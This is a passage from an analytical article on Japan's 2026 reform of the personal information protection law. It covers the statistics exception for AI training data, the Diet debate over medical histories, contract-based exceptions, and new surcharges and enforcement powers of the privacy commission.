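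Itakura's signed comments on the public sector are mostly about the data it holds. In the February 2026 talk, Itakura described a planned law under which a business could submit to the Digital Agency a plan for using government data. The agency would consult the PPC and the ministries concerned, and its approval would make the use lawful as an exception based on statute. Itakura compared this to the review boards through which municipalities used to permit exceptional uses of personal information.

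The government's examples included data on land and accidents, and information that banks could use to verify customers and detect money laundering. Itakura asked whether the government should simply amend the relevant laws at once for such uses, but advised financial companies to prepare early.

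## Personal data for AI training and the 2026 privacy reform

Itakura spent most of the February 2026 talk on a bill to amend the APPI, which the government was about to send to the Diet. Its most disputed provision would let businesses collect and share personal data for AI development without asking the people concerned. The underlying problem was already familiar in June 2023, when the PPC published its *Warning on the Use of Generative AI Services*.

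Companies that train language models use crawlers, programs that copy web pages in bulk. Some pages contain sensitive personal information, and the companies have no practical way to ask everyone for consent. On 1 June 2023 the PPC sent guidance to OpenAI, the developer of ChatGPT, telling it not to acquire such information without consent unless a statutory exception applied. The PPC asked OpenAI to try to avoid collecting sensitive information and to remove as much as it could immediately after collection. OpenAI had to delete or de-identify any that remained before turning the material into a training dataset. It also had to stop collecting sensitive information from a particular site if the person concerned or the PPC asked, unless it had a good reason to refuse.

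The PPC also warned users that a business may breach the APPI if it enters personal data into a chatbot without consent and the provider uses the data for anything except producing the answer. The business should therefore check that the provider will not train on the data.

The APPI restricts collecting sensitive information, but some of the steps for OpenAI apply only after a developer has collected it. In *The APPI Amendment Bill and Generative AI* (2026), Watanabe, Koshida, Iwata and other lawyers at the Miyake law firm write that developers still did not know whether they could lawfully collect such information from public web pages.

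Itakura illustrated the difficulty with the example of a common cold. If someone writes on social media that they have caught one, an AI developer may collect the post because the person has made the information public. If a friend posts the same news, collecting it without the person's consent is unlawful, because the friend is not on the statutory list of those whose publication removes the need for consent. To follow this rule, a crawler would have to determine who wrote each post, whom it was about, and whether the writer was on the list.

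### The exception Itakura described

In his talk, Itakura went through the PPC's *Policy for Amending the APPI* (2026), published on 9 January, point by point. The policy proposed the statistics exception, which removes the need for consent when a business uses data only to produce statistics and the like. He told the audience that this mainly meant AI development.

The exception lets a developer crawl the web and keep sensitive information that is already public, including the friend's post. It also lets companies pool their customers' data to produce statistics or train a model together. In return, businesses must announce in advance who is collecting the data for AI training, or which companies are combining their data. Itakura advised that only companies that want to use the exception need to rewrite their privacy policies.

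Itakura could not say which kinds of AI would count, and expected the PPC to settle this in guidelines. It was also unclear whether the exception would let companies send data abroad, and whether it would change the existing view that a business need not list making statistics among its purposes. Itakura explained the exception without arguing for or against it.

### What the Diet enacted

Itakura expected the government to submit the bill around May and the Diet to pass it in June or July. The Cabinet submitted it on 7 April, the lower house passed it on 26 May and the upper house passed it on 10 July. The government promulgated the law on 17 July. Masayuki Watanabe sets out the amended law article by article in *Report on the Promulgation of the Amended APPI* (2026). A few provisions, mostly on penalties, take effect on 17 January 2027. The main part, which includes the statistics exception,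 will take effect on a date the Cabinet chooses, no later than 16 July 2028.

Itakura had guessed that the main part of the reform would take effect in April 2027 or April 2028. The later date now looks more likely, because the PPC's secretariat was still proposing basic approaches to the detailed rules in October 2026. Until the main part takes effect, developers need consent to collect the friend's post.

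Under the enacted law, the exception applies only when a business analyses a large amount of information to find overall trends or characteristics, and the result is not information about an individual. The PPC's rules must also recognise the activity as unlikely to harm people's rights. According to Watanabe, analysing the purchases of 100,000 people can qualify, but judging one person's credit cannot.

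Training a general language model can also qualify, because the model learns patterns of language from large amounts of text, but a system that scores individual job applicants normally does not. Many cases are less clear. Adding general medical knowledge to a model may be acceptable, but adapting it to a particular user's habits may produce information about that user. Feeding someone's records into a finished model to get an answer about that person is a separate use and needs its own legal basis. Developers therefore have to assess each stage of their work, even if all of it is called "AI development".

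The Diet also settled Itakura's question about foreign recipients. A company may share data with a foreign recipient under the exception only if the recipient has a system that meets Japanese standards. The company must keep checking that the recipient protects the data and publish information about this.

Suppose a hospital wants to give its patients' scans to a company that is training a model to recognise tumours. Both must publish their names and describe what the company will make, and they must agree in writing that they are relying on the exception. The company must keep its notice accurate for as long as it holds the data, and may use the data only for the published purpose. It may not pass the scans to another developer under the same exception. Training the model may fit the exception even though using it to help doctors diagnose individual patients does not, but Watanabe advises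 caution about AI that estimates a particular person's health risks.

The PPC's rules will decide how strict these conditions are in practice. The PPC considered a draft work plan on 31 July (e-Gov Data Portal, *Work of the PPC after Enactment*, 2026) and, on 26 August, an outline of the matters left to orders and rules (e-Gov Data Portal, *Overview of Matters for Orders and Rules*, 2026). The secretariat's draft of 1 October would require businesses that use the exception to prevent misuse, unlawful sharing and reconstruction of the original data, keep the data secure, and delete what they no longer need. They would also have to publish their notices in a form that people can easily search. According to *AI developers in Japan face web disclosures to train on data* (Rijo, 2026), each sharing arrangement would appear on a single page that names both parties and that search engines can index.

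This is more useful to the public than a sentence in a long privacy policy, but the people whose data is used still have to find it themselves. A patient, for example, would have to think of looking for the hospital's notice, since nobody has to contact patients individually.

Hospitals could also avoid relying on the exception by hiring the AI company as a contractor. They would then have to supervise the company but would not need to publish anything. The new law directly forbids a contractor to use the data for anything beyond the job, and Watanabe treats training the contractor's own general model as a breach. Under the existing law, a contractor has hardly any duties if it cannot identify anyone from the data, which may be the case when it receives only purchase histories. Itakura could not tell from the proposal whether the reform would change this. The PPC's October draft exempts contractors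 from most duties if they only follow instructions mechanically, as in data entry, but they must still keep the data secure and use it only for the job.

### Medical histories in the Diet

The main objection in the Diet was that companies could obtain people's medical histories without their consent. The crawling rule covers only sensitive information that is public when the developer collects it, but the sharing rule also covers unpublished information. On 12 May the government confirmed to a lower-house committee that someone could receive unpublished medical histories with names attached if the purpose was to produce statistics or the like. It said that recipients could include national bodies, local governments, companies and sole traders.

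Watanabe's *Progress of the APPI Amendment Bill in the Diet* (2026) follows the debate. Members of the Centrist Reform Alliance, an opposition party, wanted hospitals to remove names and addresses before sharing patient data. The minister in charge, a former emergency doctor, replied that this is easy in a structured database, but that much medical data is unstructured and requiring removal in every case would burden hospitals too heavily. The minister added that a hospital could share only what the recipient needed. For example, a researcher following pancreatic cancer in a series of images does not need names, so a hospital that could easily delete them but left them in would break the law.

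The PPC's October draft follows this answer. A business may not share high-risk data that the recipient does not need, unless the data is technically difficult to remove. This protects patients whose names are in a separate database column better than those whose names appear throughout a doctor's written notes, which may also contain the most private details.

Opponents also pointed to an existing law that lets only certified organisations handle medical data for research. Under the general privacy law, a company with no certification could now receive medical histories for AI development. The government replied that the two laws have different purposes, and that requiring certification would discourage the uses it wanted to promote. This explains the looser rule, but it does not show that uncertified companies will handle the data as safely as certified ones.

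Doctors have a separate duty of confidentiality, and the health ministry said that the exception does not automatically release them from it. Compliance with the exception counts in favour of a disclosure, but the disclosure must be appropriate in all the circumstances to be justified. A hospital could therefore satisfy the APPI and still not know whether its doctors may hand over the records. The ministry's reasoning resembles Itakura's theory of unwritten justifications, although it concerns confidentiality rather than the APPI.

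Expert witnesses objected that training a model does not anonymise the data, because an attacker can sometimes recover personal information from the model or find out whether a particular person's record was in the training set. The government called this risk extremely low, since the exception requires developers to generalise the data until it no longer concerns individuals. But it accepted that no general method can prove that a model no longer retains someone's data, and it declined to require advance review or outside audits. A developer that takes reasonable precautions does not automatically break the law if some link to an individual remains. The low risk the government expects therefore depends on developers choosing effective precautions, which the PPC can check only afterwards.

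*Concern over the "Statistics Exception"* (2026), an article in the Communist Party's newspaper, reported concerns that witnesses raised at the upper-house hearing on 19 June. A briefing from Ryo Koriyama's office (2026), published by the Constitutional Democratic Party, warned that the law could shift towards letting data circulate without involving the people it describes. On 8 July that party, Komeito and a smaller group proposed removing sensitive information from the exception altogether. The committee rejected the amendment and approved the government's bill.

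Both houses attached non-binding resolutions indicating what the PPC should put in its rules. The lower house asked the PPC not to interpret the exception so narrowly that it became less useful. The upper house asked only for a proper interpretation. It also asked the PPC to consider the risk that models might identify people or infer sensitive facts about them, to prioritize sensitive data in its supervision, and to explain in new medical guidelines how the exception fits with doctors' duty of confidentiality.

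George Shishido (宍戸常寿), a law professor at the University of Tokyo, told a government panel in October 2025 that relying on consent when medical data is collected is both excessive and insufficient, as recorded in *Hearing Material for the Fifth Meeting on Medical Data Use* (2025). For example, a consent requirement can stop a harmless study, while a patient who signs a form has little control over how the record is used years later. On this view, rules on later use matter more than consent at collection. The Diet did little about some later uses. Critics asked for specific limits on profiling, such as inferring someone's beliefs from their purchases, but the government relied on the APPI's existing ban on improper use and on anti-discrimination rules in particular fields. Both houses asked the government to keep studying the question.

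Shishido now chairs a study group that the PPC announced on 28 October 2026 to examine how public bodies handle personal information. According to Nihon Jiji Shimbun's *PPC to Review Departmental Handling of Public Data* (2026), the group's twelve members will reconsider the practice of each department keeping its own records, partly with AI in mind, and report interim conclusions in autumn 2027.

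### Data that a contract requires

The reform also removes the need for consent in some everyday transactions. This exception is modelled on the GDPR's rule for contracts, and in the talk Itakura explained it with examples from European guidelines. A shop may use a customer's card details and billing address to complete an order. If the customer collects the parcel elsewhere, the shop does not need their home address. Targeted advertising does not qualify either, because the shop can deliver the goods without it. Itakura warned that a company cannot make a use necessary just by calling it necessary in the contract.

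The main Japanese example was a bank transfer abroad, where the duty to explain the destination country's rules makes valid consent hard to obtain. Itakura thought the new exception would probably be added to the list in Article 27, in which case the bank would not need separate consent for the foreign transfer. The enacted law does add the exception to that list.

But its wording differs from the GDPR's. A business does not need consent if the circumstances in which it obtained the data make clear that the use is not against the person's will, and therefore does not harm their interests. The PPC will specify the cases. According to Watanabe, this depends on what the person would reasonably expect, so a clause hidden in the terms of service is not enough. A hotel guest who books through a website expects it to pass their name to the hotel. A patient who agrees to see a specialist probably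 expects their doctor to send the records, so the exception might also cover referrals that now depend on implied consent, if the PPC's rules allow it.

A smaller change eases the condition that consent be hard to obtain. For instance, a business protecting life, body or property may now also proceed without consent if it has reasonable grounds for not asking. Itakura suggested that this could help a web company respond to a security threat when it has good reason not to wait for users' answers.

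### Surcharges and enforcement

Under the existing law, a company that sells data illegally can keep the money if it stops when the PPC intervenes. The amendment introduces surcharges, administrative payments based on what the company gained. They apply to certain kinds of improper use, dishonest acquisition, sharing without the required consent, and misuse of data obtained under the statistics exception. A surcharge applies only if the violation affects more than 1,000 people and causes more than minor harm, and the company failed to take due care to prevent it.

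For AI projects, due care includes checking the other party. The upper house asked about a company that shares data with a developer that promises to train a model but instead builds profiles of individuals. The government answered that the company would probably avoid a surcharge if it had taken due care, but might have to pay one if it had simply believed the promise.

Many businesses wanted to know whether they could face a surcharge for a data leak. An earlier proposal had covered serious leaks, but the January policy left them out. Itakura described two readings of the policy. In the first, the drafters excluded breaches of the duty to keep data secure, so no leak can lead to a surcharge. In the second, extremely careless handling may itself be an improper use, which the surcharge rules cover. Itakura thought the PPC might be able to impose surcharges in the worst cases on this basis.

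The enacted law makes the second reading harder to defend. As Watanabe summarises it, the surcharge for improper use mainly applies to businesses that supply data to someone they can expect to act illegally, or use it at such a person's request. A company that loses data through carelessness does neither. It also receives no payment for the leak. The government told the Diet that it had excluded security failures partly because the money a company saves by neglecting security is hard to calculate. The Communist Party objected that most serious leaks result from this neglect, and the government agreed that it could reconsider the exclusion at the next three-year review.

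Itakura complained that the PPC enforces the rules on security but hardly ever those on consent or purpose, which he considered more important. He said that Japan pays too much attention to leaks compared with other countries. The volume of leak reports may be one reason. Itakura noted that the most common report concerns a single item of sensitive information, and Rijo puts leaks affecting one person at 84% of all reports. The PPC's draft rules may let businesses report such cases in batches, which could free some of its staff for other work.

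Surcharges partly address Itakura's complaint, since they punish sharing without consent and not poor security. But they do not apply when a business uses data for a purpose it never announced, unless it obtained the data under the statistics exception. Uga told BUSINESS LAWYERS that the PPC will also no longer have to wait until serious harm is imminent before issuing an ordinary order, although it must still normally make a recommendation first. Uga would have dropped the recommendation step, because data spreads quickly once it is online.

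These powers will change little unless the PPC investigates consent and purpose more often. Both houses of the Diet asked the government to give the PPC more staff and money. The government told the Diet that it would judge the reform partly by how many notices are published under the statistics exception and how often the PPC gives guidance, recommendations or orders. To answer Itakura's criticism, the government would also have to report how many of those interventions concerned something other than security.
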